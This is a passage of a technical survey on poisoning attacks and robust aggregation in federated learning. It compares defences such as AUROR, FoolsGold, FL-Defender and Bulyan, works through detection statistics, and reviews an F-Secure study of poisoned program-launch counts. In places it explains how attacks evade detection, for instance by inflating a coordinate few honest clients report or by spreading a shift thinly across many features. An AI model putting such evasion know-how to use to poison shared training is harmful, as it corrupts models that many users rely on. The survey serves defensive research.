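This matters because the attackers still have a small influence. Suppose four of ten clients send −1.9 and the six honest ones send 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The median is 0.085, about 1.2 honest spreads below the honest mean. One such shift hardly matters, but the attackers can repeat it in the same direction every round. A server that had identified the attackers could exclude them. It could also retrain without them, as AUROR does, or subtract their past contributions, as FedTrident does.

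The server could get some of this information by recording how often it trims each client's values. If honest clients are alike, each should have its values trimmed on a fraction of about 2β of the coordinates, and a client trimmed far more often is worth investigating.

### Choosing features by their importance to the model

The tests so far treat all coordinates alike. AUROR selects those on which the clients split into two groups, while FoolsGold, the defence in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, selects them by how much they matter to the model.

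FoolsGold targets sybils, which are many clients under one attacker's control. Unlike an outlier test, it looks for updates that are too similar, because sybils pursue the same goal and their updates should resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It then reduces the influence of any client whose total closely matches another's. This method doesn't assume that most clients are honest.

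Unimportant features can distort this comparison. Suppose two clients' totals on three features are (1, 1, 5) and (1, 1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −0.85, so they look nearly opposite. If the third feature has no effect on the model's answers and the server ignores it, the similarity is 1.

FoolsGold judges importance by the size of each parameter in the shared model's output layer, because a large weight there has a large effect on the class scores. The server can keep only the most important features or weight all of them by importance. The paper calls important features "indicative", but AUROR uses that word for something else.

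The test of this step used a digit model with 7,840 parameters and two sybils that added noise to make their updates look different. The attack succeeded when the server compared all the features, but its success rate was close to zero when the server kept fewer than 10% of them. At 1%, the model's accuracy began to fall because honest clients also looked alike on so few features. Weighting every feature by its importance worked about as well as the best cut-off, and the server doesn't have to choose a cut-off.

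This is the only attack for which the paper tests the selection step in detail, and most of its other experiments omit that step. The paper sorts features into those that matter to both the model and the attack, those that matter only to the model, and those that matter to neither. It omits features that matter only to the attack, although it describes backdoor attacks as exploiting unused input features, such as pixels that are always black. The model's weights for such pixels may be small when the attack begins, in which case the server would ignore these features or give them little importance until the backdoor had started to work.

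FoolsGold performs worst against a single malicious client, because no other malicious client is sending similar updates. The FoolsGold paper recommends combining it with a method that handles this case. FoolsGold can penalise honest clients whose updates resemble each other, a problem *FedNIA* also points out.

This second limit is more serious in some experiments than in others. In the original tests, with ten honest clients and five sybils, the attack success rate stayed below 1% even when all the honest clients held similar data. When Jebreel and colleagues later ran FoolsGold on the same digits, split evenly among 100 clients, the attack succeeded almost every time. A likely reason for the difference is the amount of training per round. Clients in the original experiments mostly trained on one small batch of examples at a time, which left a lot of random variation between honest updates.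 Jebreel and colleagues had each client train on its whole dataset three times before reporting, which averages out much of that variation.

### Looking only at the last layer

For deep networks, FoolsGold examines only the output layer, because the importance of earlier weights is harder to judge. Two defences from 2022 also examine only that layer, on the grounds that false labels show most clearly there.

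The label-flipping defence of Jebreel and colleagues narrows the test the most. It uses k-means to split the clients into two groups based on the gradients of only two output units, those with the largest gradient magnitudes summed over all clients. To decide which group is malicious, the server multiplies each group's share of the clients by a measure of how widely its gradients spread in direction, and excludes the group with the lower product. For example, if 6 of 20 clients form a group with a spread of 30°, that group scores 0.3 · 30 = 9. The other 14, with a spread of 80°, score 0.7 · 80 = 56, so the server excludes the six.

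This method has no equivalent of AUROR's α, so the server always excludes one of the two groups, even when every client is honest. This seems to have done little harm in the tests without malicious clients, presumably because the clients it kept held enough similar data. When each client holds only one class, the server switches to a clustering method that finds the number of groups by itself. The server therefore needs to know roughly how the data is distributed.

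On digits with similar clients, this defence had no advantage over the median or trimmed mean until half the clients were malicious. It did have an advantage on small photographs with a network of 11 million parameters. Jebreel and colleagues measured how much accuracy on the attacked class fluctuated during training by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. With similar clients, 40% of them malicious, this ratio was 0.14 for their defence, 0.26 for plain averaging and 0.31 for the median. Without an attack, it was 0.13 for plain averaging.

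Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022), in *FL-Defender*, keep the whole last layer but don't compare its coordinates directly:

1. For every pair of clients, the server computes the cosine similarity of their last-layer gradients, which gives each client a list of similarities.
2. It compresses each list to two numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
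3. It takes the median of each of the two numbers across clients as the centre, and measures how closely each client's pair points in the centre's direction.
4. It adds this closeness to a running total for each client, and weights the client's update by how far its total exceeds the lowest quarter of totals. Clients in that quarter get a weight of zero.

The two numbers count as features here, although neither belongs to a single parameter. About a quarter of the clients have no influence in a given round, whether or not any are malicious. This fits the paper's assumption that at most 20% of clients are malicious.

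The main test used 20 clients and the same photographs, and the malicious clients labelled dogs as cats. The table gives the share of dogs that the finished model classified as cats.

| | Similar data, no attack | Similar data, 4 malicious | Heterogeneous data, no attack | Heterogeneous data, 4 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 15.6% | 33.6% | 14.9% | 29.6% |
| Median | 14.4% | 25.3% | 13.6% | 32.3% |
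| Trimmed mean | 13.5% | 31.6% | 14.8% | 33.6% |
| FoolsGold | 12.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| FL-Defender | 13.1% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 16.6% |

Even a clean model misclassifies about one dog in seven as a cat, so FL-Defender removes most of the attack's effect in both settings. The median and trimmed mean do slightly worse than plain averaging when the data is heterogeneous.

Backdoors are harder to detect. A client that plants one also trains on correctly labelled images of the same class, which partly cancel the signal in the last layer. FL-Defender kept the backdoor success rate close to its level without an attack when clients had similar data. Every method did poorly when the photographs varied between clients, though FL-Defender did better than the others. Jebreel and colleagues left backdoors to future work.

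The last layer of this network has 5,130 parameters, about 0.05% of the total, and the label-flipping defence examines only a fifth of those. Neither defence checks any other layer. The papers give good reasons why this is enough against attackers who poison their data and then train normally. But an attacker who writes the update directly could change the earlier layers and leave the last one looking ordinary, and neither paper tests this attack.

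### How the older rules compare now

The median and trimmed mean are still standard baselines. Both *FedLAD* (2025) and *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) compare new defences with them. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. They conclude that the coordinate-wise median works well against early, simple attacks such as random noise or reversed signs, while AUROR remains vulnerable to them. They also describe later attacks that use the statistics of honest updates to stay within normal limits, and these are harder for either method to detect.

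*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) shows how much the result depends on the attack. In one experiment, what appear to be error rates range across conditions from 7% to 58% for the median and from 8% to 42% for the trimmed mean. Against two backdoor attacks on three datasets, the same rules seem to limit the attack success rate to between 2% and 6%. In the FL-Defender experiments, however, a backdoor on heterogeneous digit data succeeded nearly 100% of the time against both rules.

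## Why is an attack on every feature easier to flag than an attack on one?

An attack that shifts every feature is easier to flag than an attack that shifts one, if the shift per feature is the same. With twenty shifted features, the server has twenty chances to detect a shift, and it can also combine evidence that would be too weak on any single feature. But if the attacker divides a fixed total change among more features, each shift gets smaller, and under some tests the one-feature attack becomes easier to flag.

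In a simple model of both attacks, the server checks $d=20$ features of each client. It subtracts the honest mean from each value and divides by the honest spread, so an honest client's results $z_1,\dots,z_{20}$ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A malicious client's values vary in the same way, except that the attack adds a shift to one or all of them. The model overstates how well the server can detect attacks, because in practice the server has to estimate the honest mean and spread from a mixture of clients. It also ignores the correlations that real features often have.

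### Three ways to combine the features

The server has twenty values per client but needs a single decision. It can get one in several ways:

- The max rule flags a client if its most extreme feature is too far out: $\max_j |z_j| > t$.
- The count rule flags a client if too many of its features are extreme: at least $k$ of the values $|z_j|$ exceed a cut-off $c$.
- The sum rule flags a client if its squared deviations add up to too much: $\sum_j z_j^2 > T$.

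To compare the rules fairly, the server sets each one to a false alarm rate of 5%. Under the max rule, an honest client passes only if all twenty values lie within $t$, so

$$\bigl(1-2\bar\Phi(t)\bigr)^{20}=0.95,$$

where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a bell-curve value exceeds $t$. This gives $t\approx 3.02$. A server with only one feature to check could use 1.96, so each extra feature makes the max rule a little less sensitive to the others.

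For the count rule, the server can call a feature extreme if it lies more than 2.03 honest spreads from the mean, and flag clients with three or more extreme features. An honest client has 0.84 extreme features on average and has three or more about 5% of the time. For the sum rule, an honest client's total averages 20 with a standard deviation of 6.3 and exceeds 31.4 in 5% of cases.

### The same shift on one feature or on twenty

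Suppose an attack shifts features by 1.5 standard deviations of the honest values. On a single feature, this shift is unremarkable because 13% of honest values lie at least that far from the mean. The table shows the share of clients that each rule flags.

| Rule | Honest clients | One-feature attack | All-feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 5% | 11% | 74% |
| Count | 5% | 9% | 96% |
| Sum | 5% | 10% | 99.6% |

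None of the rules works well against the one-feature attack. Under the max rule, the shifted value passes the cut-off of 3.02 only if its random part is above 1.52, which happens about 6.5% of the time. The other nineteen features set off a false alarm about 4.8% of the time, so the server flags the attack about 11% of the time in total. In the all-feature attack, each of the twenty features has a 6.5% chance of passing the cut-off. The probability that none does is $0.935^{20}\approx 0.26$, so the server flags this attack about 74% of the time.

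The sum rule gains the most from the extra features. A shift of $\mu$ raises the expected square of a value from 1 to $1+\mu^2$, which is 3.25 here. The expected total is therefore 20 for an honest client, 22.25 for a one-feature attack and 65 for an all-feature attack. The one-feature attack adds only about a third of the honest standard deviation, which is too little to distinguish from noise, while the all-feature attack adds about seven standard deviations.

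The count rule flags a client only when the count reaches three, and an attack on one feature adds at most one. At least two of the client's other features must also be extreme by chance, which happens only 19% of the time. The detection rate for a one-feature attack therefore can't rise above 19%, even if the attacker shifts the feature by a thousand honest spreads.

### AUROR's vote

AUROR's vote resembles a count rule, but its threshold is a share of the indicative features rather than a fixed number. If only one feature is indicative, that feature alone decides which clients the server excludes. Marchal and colleagues instead describe the vote as excluding a client that is suspicious at least $q$ times. If $q$ is 2 or more, a single indicative feature could never be enough to exclude a client. Shen and colleagues are themselves inconsistent, using a number of times in their overview but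 50% of the indicative features in their detailed design.

Under the share version, features on which honest clients vary can outweigh the attacked ones, as client D's unusual value did in the six-client example. Suppose malicious clients fall in the smaller group on $a$ attacked features, and honest variation makes $h$ other features indicative. A malicious client then scores at least $a/(a+h)$, so its exclusion is certain only if $a$ is greater than $h$. A one-feature attack meets that condition only when $h$ is zero. An attack on all twenty features always meets it, because no other features remain to count toward $h$.

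But AUROR can't add up weak evidence across features, because it decides whether each feature is indicative before it counts any votes. In a large round without an attack, k-means splits a bell curve in half, with centres about 1.6 honest spreads apart. The threshold α has to be larger than this, or every feature would be indicative. If a fifth of the clients shift a feature by 1.5 spreads, the distance between the centres rises only to about 1.9. With α at 2 honest spreads, AUROR would typically find no indicative feature in either attack and exclude nobody, although the sum rule flags 99.6% of the all-feature attackers.

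### The same total shift

The comparison so far gives the all-feature attacker much more to work with. One way to measure this is the total size of the shift, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts:

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\dots+\mu_d^2}.$$

The one-feature attack moved the client's list of features a straight-line distance of 1.5, while the all-feature attack moved it $1.5\sqrt{20}\approx 6.7$.

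The total size is now fixed at 6, so a one-feature attack shifts its feature by 6 honest spreads. An all-feature attack shifts each feature by $6/\sqrt{20}\approx 1.34$ honest spreads if there are 20 features, or by 0.06 if there are 10,000. The server again accepts a 5% false alarm rate.

| Features checked | Max rule, one-feature attack | Max rule, all-feature attack | Sum rule, either attack |
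|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 62% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 5.2% | 8% |

With 10,000 features, the earlier result reverses under the max rule, and the attack on one feature is easier to flag. Checking 10,000 features instead of 20 raises the cut-off only from 3.02 to 4.56, because very large values are rare on a bell curve. A shift of 6 on one feature usually exceeds either cut-off. The all-feature attack must divide the same total among 500 times as many features, which leaves a shift of only 0.06 on each. A value then still needs a random part of 4.50 to pass 4.56, so the server flags malicious clients hardly more often than honest ones.

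The sum rule is equally likely to detect either attack, because its detection rate depends only on the total size of the shift. Both attacks add $\Delta^2=36$ to the expected sum. With 20 features, this is almost six times the sum's standard deviation for honest updates, which is 6.3. With 10,000 features that standard deviation rises to 141, so the rule loses most of its power against both attacks.

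The count rule still catches more spread-out attacks than one-feature attacks. With 20 features, it catches about 90% of spread-out attacks of size 6 and 19% of one-feature attacks, for the reason given above. So which attack is easier to flag depends on the rule as well as on how the attacks are compared.

The right comparison depends on what limits the attacker. If the server clips every feature to a fixed range, an attacker can shift each of twenty features as far as it could shift one alone. If the server instead limits the distance between a client's update and the others, the limit applies to the total shift across all features. A client that only mislabels its data doesn't choose how many features shift or how far, since both result from training.

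### The room that a distance limit leaves

Many defences compare whole updates by distance. Krum, for example, adds up each update's squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. A squared distance is a sum of squared differences, so these defences work much like the sum rule. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) argue in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that such defences allow more harm on a single coordinate as models grow.

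Suppose honest updates have a spread of $s$ on each of $d$ coordinates. An honest update then lies about $s\sqrt d$ from the honest mean, so the server must tolerate distances of that order to avoid rejecting honest clients. A limit on the total distance doesn't control how much of it comes from any one coordinate, so in principle a single coordinate could account for nearly all of it.

With 20 coordinates, $\sqrt d$ is 4.5 honest spreads, not much more than the max rule's cut-off. For the smaller digit network in the first section, $\sqrt d$ is 446 honest spreads, while the max rule's cut-off for that many features would be about 5.2.

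A limit on the largest single difference has the opposite weakness. It holds every coordinate to the same narrow range, but all of them can be near the edge at once. With 20 features and a cut-off of 3.02, an update could pass the max rule at a total distance of $3.02\sqrt{20}\approx 13.5$ honest spreads from the mean, about three times as far as a typical honest update. El Mhamdi and colleagues also point out this trade-off. A server that uses only one kind of distance is therefore exposed to one of the two kinds of attack.

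Their answer is an aggregation rule called Bulyan, which checks the whole update first and then each coordinate. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it works as follows, in the restatement by *FedGraM* (2025):

1. The server applies an existing rule such as Krum, sets aside the update closest to its result, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has selected $\theta=n-2f$ of them.
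2. For each coordinate, the server finds the median of the selected values and averages the $\theta-2f$ values closest to that median.

Suppose there are 11 clients and at most two are malicious. The server selects seven updates and, for each coordinate, averages the three values closest to the median. If both malicious updates are among the seven, the values for some coordinate might be −1.9, −1.9, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12. The median is 0.09, so the server averages 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 and gets 0.09, compared with a mean of 0.10 for the five honest values.

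A malicious value can still enter the average, but only if it lies at least as close to the median as some honest value that the server leaves out. This keeps it within the range of ordinary disagreement among honest clients. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, an attacker can still shift each coordinate by an amount on the order of $\sigma/\sqrt d$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the whole update and $d$ is the number of coordinates. If the spread is similar on all coordinates, this is about the honest spread of one coordinate, so the possible shift per coordinate no longer grows with the size of the model.

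Bulyan needs at least $4f+3$ clients. With 100 clients it tolerates 24 malicious ones, about half as many as the coordinate-wise median. It also inherits a condition from Krum. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), which analyses a version that keeps two fewer values in each step, requires the noise in honest updates to be small compared with the true gradient, by a factor $\kappa$. If $h=n-f$ is the number of honest clients, then

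$$\kappa^2=2h+\frac{2f\,\bigl[(f+1)(h-1)-1\bigr]}{h-f-2}.$$

$\kappa$ is about 6 for 11 clients with two malicious, and about 36 for 100 clients with 20 malicious. The noise in the condition is that of the whole update, which grows with the number of coordinates, so the condition is hard to meet for a large model. It is even harder to meet if clients add noise for privacy, as they did in AUROR's setting. When the condition isn't met, the proof no longer applies, though Bulyan may still work in practice. Like the median, Bulyan protects the average but doesn't identify which clients the server should exclude.

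### Sparse and dense signals

Statisticians studied the same trade-off before federated learning existed. A geneticist may test hundreds of thousands of DNA positions, of which only a few are related to a disease, and want to know whether there is any signal. The signal is sparse if it appears in few measurements and dense if it appears in many. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares the max rule with analysis of variance, a classical method that amounts to the sum rule when the noise level is known.

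They find that when only one of $d$ features is shifted, the sum rule needs a shift on the order of $d^{1/4}$ to detect it, while the max rule needs about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$. For the digit network, these are about 21 and 5 honest spreads. The 21 is far below the 446 in the previous argument because the statistical model assumes that the client's other features vary as an honest client's would, and this variation already uses up most of the tolerated distance. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead let the client choose every number in its update.

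The count rule's weakness is that someone has to decide in advance what counts as extreme. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a version that avoids this decision. The idea comes from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students at Princeton in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

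Tukey proposed measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance, in standard deviations. He suggested treating a value of 2 or more as a sign that something real is present. For a client with 250 features, the chance expectation is 12.5 and the standard deviation is 3.4, so it would take 20 extreme features to pass 2. Donoho and Jin repeat the calculation for many definitions of "extreme" and keep the largest result:

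$$\mathrm{HC}=\max_{0<a\le a_0}\frac{\sqrt d\,\bigl(F(a)-a\bigr)}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}.$$

Here $F(a)$ is the share of the client's features that are so extreme that an honest feature would be at least as extreme with probability at most $a$. The setting $a_0$ is the largest value of $a$ that the server considers. This statistic is called higher criticism.

When a small fraction of values are shifted, the shift can be easier to detect by counting only values well above its size. One of Donoho and Jin's simulations has a million values, of which a thousand are shifted upward by 2.04. By chance alone, about 20,900 values would exceed 2.04, with a standard deviation of 143, and the shift adds about 480, or 3.4 standard deviations. At twice the shift, 4.07, chance alone gives only about 23 values, with a standard deviation of 4.8, and the shift adds 21, or 4.3 standard deviations. The shift is easier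 to detect there because unshifted values become rare faster than shifted ones. The max rule, which looks only at the largest value, works less well and would detect this signal less than half the time at a 5% false alarm rate.

### The detection boundary

For sparse signals, there is a sharp line between shifts that a good test can find and shifts that no test can find. Yuri Ingster derived it, and Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism works everywhere above it. Let the attack shift $d^{1-b}$ of the $d$ features, so that a larger $b$ means fewer shifted features, and let each shift be $\mu=\sqrt{2r\ln d}$. The boundary is

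$$r^*(b)=\begin{cases} b-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<b\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \bigl(1-\sqrt{1-b}\bigr)^2, & \tfrac34<b<1.\end{cases}$$

If $r$ is above $r^*(b)$, the false alarm rate and the share of missed attacks can both approach zero as $d$ grows. If $r$ is below it, even a test designed for the exact number and size of the shifts does no better than guessing in the limit.

The max rule's boundary is $(1-\sqrt{1-b})^2$ throughout. The rule therefore matches the best possible test when $b$ is at least 3/4, but needs larger shifts than necessary when $b$ is between 1/2 and 3/4. In that range, the most extreme features are mostly honest, and the evidence of an attack is a slight surplus of moderately extreme values. A test that sums evidence over all the features does badly on sparse signals. Donoho and Jin prove this for Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the individual probabilities.

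Dense signals, with $b$ at or below 1/2, follow a different law. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the sum rule is then essentially the best available, and that it succeeds once the total size of the shift is well above $d^{1/4}$. Putting the two results together for 10,000 features gives the approximate limits of detection:

| Shifted features | Shift per feature | Total size of the shift | A rule that reaches the limit |
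|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | Max |
| 10 | 2.1 | 6.8 | Max |
| 40 | 1.4 | 8.6 | Higher criticism |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10 | Sum |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | Sum |

The second column falls as more features shift, and in this sense an all-feature attack is easier to flag. The third column rises, so an attacker who divides a fixed total among more features becomes harder to detect. But the rise stops at about $\sqrt d$ shifted features, which is 100 here. Dividing the total further doesn't make the attack harder for the sum rule to detect.

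These limits apply as $d$ becomes very large and are only rough at $d = 10{,}000$. A one-feature shift of 4.3 is on the boundary, and the max rule flags it 42% of the time. Donoho and Jin warn that reliable detection close to the boundary can require an enormous number of values.

Mislabelled data can produce attacks near the boundary between sparse and dense. For the final layer of AUROR's traffic-sign network, the boundary is at about $\sqrt{2795}\approx 53$ shifted features. The attack on the bicycle signs, with 36 indicative features, is slightly sparse, and the attack on the speed-limit signs, with 55, is slightly dense. The comparison is rough because AUROR counts only features whose groups are more than α apart and may miss many smaller shifts. Still, it suggests that a server can't rely on attacks being very sparse or very dense.

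When the type of attack is unknown, a server can run two rules together. Arias-Castro and colleagues suggest combining the sum rule with higher criticism, using stricter cut-offs to limit false alarms. Pairing the sum and max rules is simpler and already does well in the model above. If each rule has a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the pair's rate is at most 5%. With 20 features and a total shift of 6, the pair catches more than 99% of one-feature attacks and at least 96% of all-feature attacks. With 10,000 features, it still catches about 90% of one-feature attacks, compared with 93% for the max rule alone. All-feature attacks remain almost undetectable by either method.

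Marchal and colleagues used a similar pairing in their 18 features for protecting counts of program launches. For each band of rare program pairs, one feature measures the share of the most frequent pair and is meant to expose an attack that inflates one count. Another measures the band's total share and is meant to expose an attack that inflates many. Their test of the attack on many counts added 60,862 launches to each model, 37 times as many as their test of the attack on one. Of the six total shares they plotted, three rose from at most about 0.00001 to between 0.01 and 0.5.

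## Do experiments find one-feature attacks harder to detect?

Two studies come close to testing whether one-feature attacks are harder to detect. In both, the attacks that affect more features also differ in size or type, so any difference in detection may not be due to the number of features alone.

### A model of which programs start which

Marchal and colleagues ran the more informative study at F-Secure in 2020, for SHERPA, an EU project on the ethics of AI and big data. Their shared model, introduced in the first section, uses counts of program launches to spot suspicious behaviour. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021), F-Secure's summary of the work, gives an example. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and other programs often start the Windows command line, but Word hardly ever starts the command line, so it is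 a strong sign of a phishing attack when it does.

The server adds up the clients' counts and gives every pair of programs a score. Apart from a few small constants, the score for program A starting program B is

$$s(A,B)=\frac{c_{AB}/T}{(c_A/T)\,(c_B/T)},$$

where $c_{AB}$ is the number of times A started B, $c_A$ the number of times A started anything, $c_B$ the number of times anything started B, and $T$ the number of launches in total. Suppose Word accounts for 1% of all launches and 2% of all launches are of the command line. If the two were unrelated, Word would start the command line in 200 of every million launches. If it does so in only 2, the score is 0.01.

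The server sorts launches into ten categories by score. Category 1 holds the 90% with the highest scores, category 2 holds the next 9%, and each later category holds about a tenth as many launches as the one before. An attacker who plans to use a rare pair in a break-in wants the model to put it in a low-numbered category, where it looks ordinary.

Marchal and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The single-pair attack inflates the count of the pair the attacker wants to hide. The many-pair attack adds other rare pairs so that the hidden pair stands out less. To look for either attack, the server compares the 18 summary features from the first section, which are two shares of the client's launches for each of categories 2 to 10. The single-pair attack shifts at least two of these features and the many-pair attack at least three, a much narrower contrast than the one between one feature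 and twenty in the previous section's model.

### AUROR and the elliptic envelope

The researchers compared two detectors on the same 18 features. The first was a version of AUROR without the threshold α. It treated all 18 features as indicative and excluded any client that fell in the smaller group on at least four of them. The second was an elliptic envelope, which learns from honest models which combinations of feature values are normal and flags any other combination. They trained it on 18,291 models from the week before the test.

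The attacks targeted five rare pairs. For each pair, the researchers poisoned 1,000 of 3,149 client models at once, each with a full-size attack. The table shows how many of the 1,000 poisoned models AUROR flagged. Each target pair is named after the program it starts.

| Target pair | Single-pair attack | Many-pair attack |
|---|---|---|
| cabarc.exe | 1,000 | 664 |
| check_mk_agent.exe | 875 | 956 |
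| conhost.exe | 943 | 963 |
| OUTLOOK.EXE | 876 | 962 |
| WerFault.exe | 917 | 931 |

The elliptic envelope flagged all 1,000 in every one of the ten tests, so its results can't show which attack is easier to detect.

As expected, AUROR flagged the many-pair attack more often than the single-pair attack for four of the five targets, by an average of 5 percentage points. But for the fifth, cabarc.exe, it flagged the single-pair attack much more often. Over all five targets, its average detection rate was 92% for the single-pair attack and 90% for the many-pair attack.

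The size of the attack probably explains the exception. To make the cabarc.exe pair look ordinary, a single client had to add about 2.7 million launches, while the other four targets needed between 14,000 and 86,000. An ordinary client seems to report between 15,000 and 160,000 launches in total, because 1,630 extra launches made up 1% to 10% of a client's total in a smaller attack. Adding 2.7 million launches to one pair would make it more than 94% of the client's total and divide every other pair's share by at least 17. The features are shares of that total, so an attack this large on a single count can shift most of the 18 features.

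This may also help explain how AUROR caught the single-pair attack. An attack that shifts two features should produce only two of the four votes needed to exclude a client. The other two must come from shrinking shares or from honest variation between clients, and Marchal and colleagues don't say which.

The single-pair attack also achieved more. Without a defence, it moved four of the five targets to category 1 and the fifth to category 2. At best, the many-pair attack moved four targets to category 4 and left cabarc.exe in category 5. A fair comparison could match the attacks by launches added, shift per feature or harm done, but the study did not match them on any of these.

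Even the elliptic envelope's false alarms aren't comparable between the two attacks, because the tests used different contamination settings. Contamination is the share of its training models that the detector treats as outliers when it draws the boundary. In the single-pair tests it was 0.05, and 13% to 15% of the flagged models were honest. In the many-pair tests it was 0.001, and at most 0.3% were. The lower setting flags fewer models, but it still caught every many-pair attack. Marchal and colleagues report no matching test of the single-pair attack, though in an earlier trial that pooled nine attacks, the 0.001 setting caught 4,477 of 4,500 poisoned models.

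### The same attack in different sizes

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of size. The researchers divided the single-pair attack's launches equally among 5, 10, 20 or 50 malicious clients. Across the five targets, AUROR's detection rate fell from 80% with 5 malicious clients to 46% with 50.

That trend has two possible causes, because the number of malicious clients changes along with the size of each one's shift. But in the runs with fifty clients, the number of inflated pairs is also the same for all five targets, while the amount each client adds varies widely. The launches per client below are each attack's total divided by fifty.

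| Target pair | Launches added per client | Flagged by AUROR | Flagged by the elliptic envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OUTLOOK.EXE | 290 | 8 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| check_mk_agent.exe | 320 | 7 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| WerFault.exe | 720 | 14 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| conhost.exe | 1,800 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| cabarc.exe | 56,000 | 47 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Among attacks that inflate exactly one pair, AUROR's detection rate rises from about 15% to 94% as attack size increases. That range is far larger than the 5-point gap between single-pair and many-pair attacks, so in this data size affects detection much more than the number of pairs inflated. The targets fall in more than one category, which might explain some of the variation, but detection rates follow attack size almost perfectly.

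The elliptic envelope missed one malicious client out of 250, using the same 18 features. An attack that is hard for one method to detect can therefore be easy for another. Marchal and colleagues conclude that AUROR suits large, obvious attacks and misses smaller ones. The elliptic envelope also had an advantage over AUROR. It learned what normal models look like before the attack began, while AUROR could only compare the clients in the current round.

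### Why trimming 10% failed

The study also tested rules that keep every client and limit extreme values. Trimming the top 10% of counts failed for all five targets, even though it should remove a count as large as 14,000 when honest clients report single-digit counts.

Trimming had no effect because so few clients report a rare pair. Most of the 3,149 clients never see the pair and have a count of zero, so the researchers trimmed only among clients with a positive count. One to five honest clients reported each target, and adding one malicious client brought the total to between two and six counts. Since 10% of six is less than one, the server removed nothing.

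The same arithmetic explains the results at higher trimming levels. The table gives the number of counts the server removes, rounded down. The server always removes the largest counts first.

| Target pair | Honest clients reporting it | One malicious client, 30% trimmed | One malicious client, 50% trimmed | Five malicious clients, 50% trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WerFault.exe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
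| check_mk_agent.exe | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| cabarc.exe | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| conhost.exe | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OUTLOOK.EXE | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

At 30%, the rule failed for the first two targets and worked for the other three, as expected. At 50%, it stopped the attack every time when there was one malicious client. With five, it failed for every target except OUTLOOK.EXE, the only one for which the server removes all five false counts. With ten, it failed for all five targets.

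Trimming 10% of all 3,149 values, including zeros, would have removed the false counts. It would also have removed every honest count for these pairs and for most others, because most pairs are reported by fewer than ten clients.

The median failed in the same way. It stopped one malicious client but not five, again except for OUTLOOK.EXE. Five clients are only 0.16% of all the clients, but they are a majority of those that report the pair, and a statistic computed one feature at a time uses only the values reported for that feature. This is an advantage of attacking one coordinate, since the attacker can choose one for which hardly any honest client has a value.

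The many-pair attack was harder for the median and 50% trimming to block than the narrower attack, although it did less damage. Neither the median nor trimming at any level fully prevented it, even with only one malicious client. A malicious client was usually the only one to report the pairs it added, so the median for those pairs was its own value.

### False alarms with and without an attack

AUROR flagged 568 (18%) of the 3,149 models with no attack, and the elliptic envelope flagged 241 (8%) at a contamination of 0.05. Marchal and colleagues attribute AUROR's false alarms to its clustering, which has difficulty forming groups of very unequal size. Leaving out α must also have contributed, so the original AUROR might have raised fewer false alarms.

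The study also gives AUROR a false alarm rate of only 0.3% on a larger set of 18,736 models, which is hard to reconcile with the 568 false alarms in the smaller set. The larger set covers a week that includes the day the smaller set covers, and those 568 models alone would be 3% of it. The 18% figure fits the other results better, because AUROR's precision of about 70% in the single-pair tests implies that it flagged 18% to 19% of the honest models.

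AUROR did no better than chance at detecting the smallest attacks. It flagged 16% of the fifty clients that attacked the OUTLOOK.EXE pair and 14% of those that attacked check_mk_agent.exe, both below its false alarm rate for honest clients.

False alarms did limited harm to the shared model. Without an attack, removing the 568 models AUROR flagged changed the category of the more common pairs by 0.26 on average, and removing those the elliptic envelope flagged changed it by 0.14. The median and 50% trimming, which exclude nobody, changed it by 0.92 and 1.13, several times as much as the detectors did.

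F-Secure then ran the elliptic envelope on a live experimental system for three months, from July to October 2020, with contamination set to 0.001. The server received more than 40,000 models a day and discarded 20 to 80 of them, or 0.05% to 0.2%. The discard rate stayed roughly stable without retraining. Most flagged clients were flagged only once, but a few dozen were flagged 10 to 45 times.

The researchers examined 20 of these repeat cases. Five were servers running maintenance tasks, four ran rare but harmless software, and six had recently installed or were updating software. One was malfunctioning, one belonged to a user doing unusual work such as malware analysis, two were undergoing security tests, and one showed nothing abnormal. Excluding a few of these probably helped, since a model meant to recognise attacks shouldn't learn to treat simulated attacks as normal. But the deployment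 had no known attackers, so it measures only false alarms.

### One altered column in network traffic

Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, reach a much stronger conclusion about attacks on one feature. They trained a neural network to separate harmless from malicious network traffic, using two public datasets, CIC and UNSW, of about a million records each. One of the two clients was malicious. In some of its records, it either flipped the labels or altered the values of the single input feature that mattered most to the classification.

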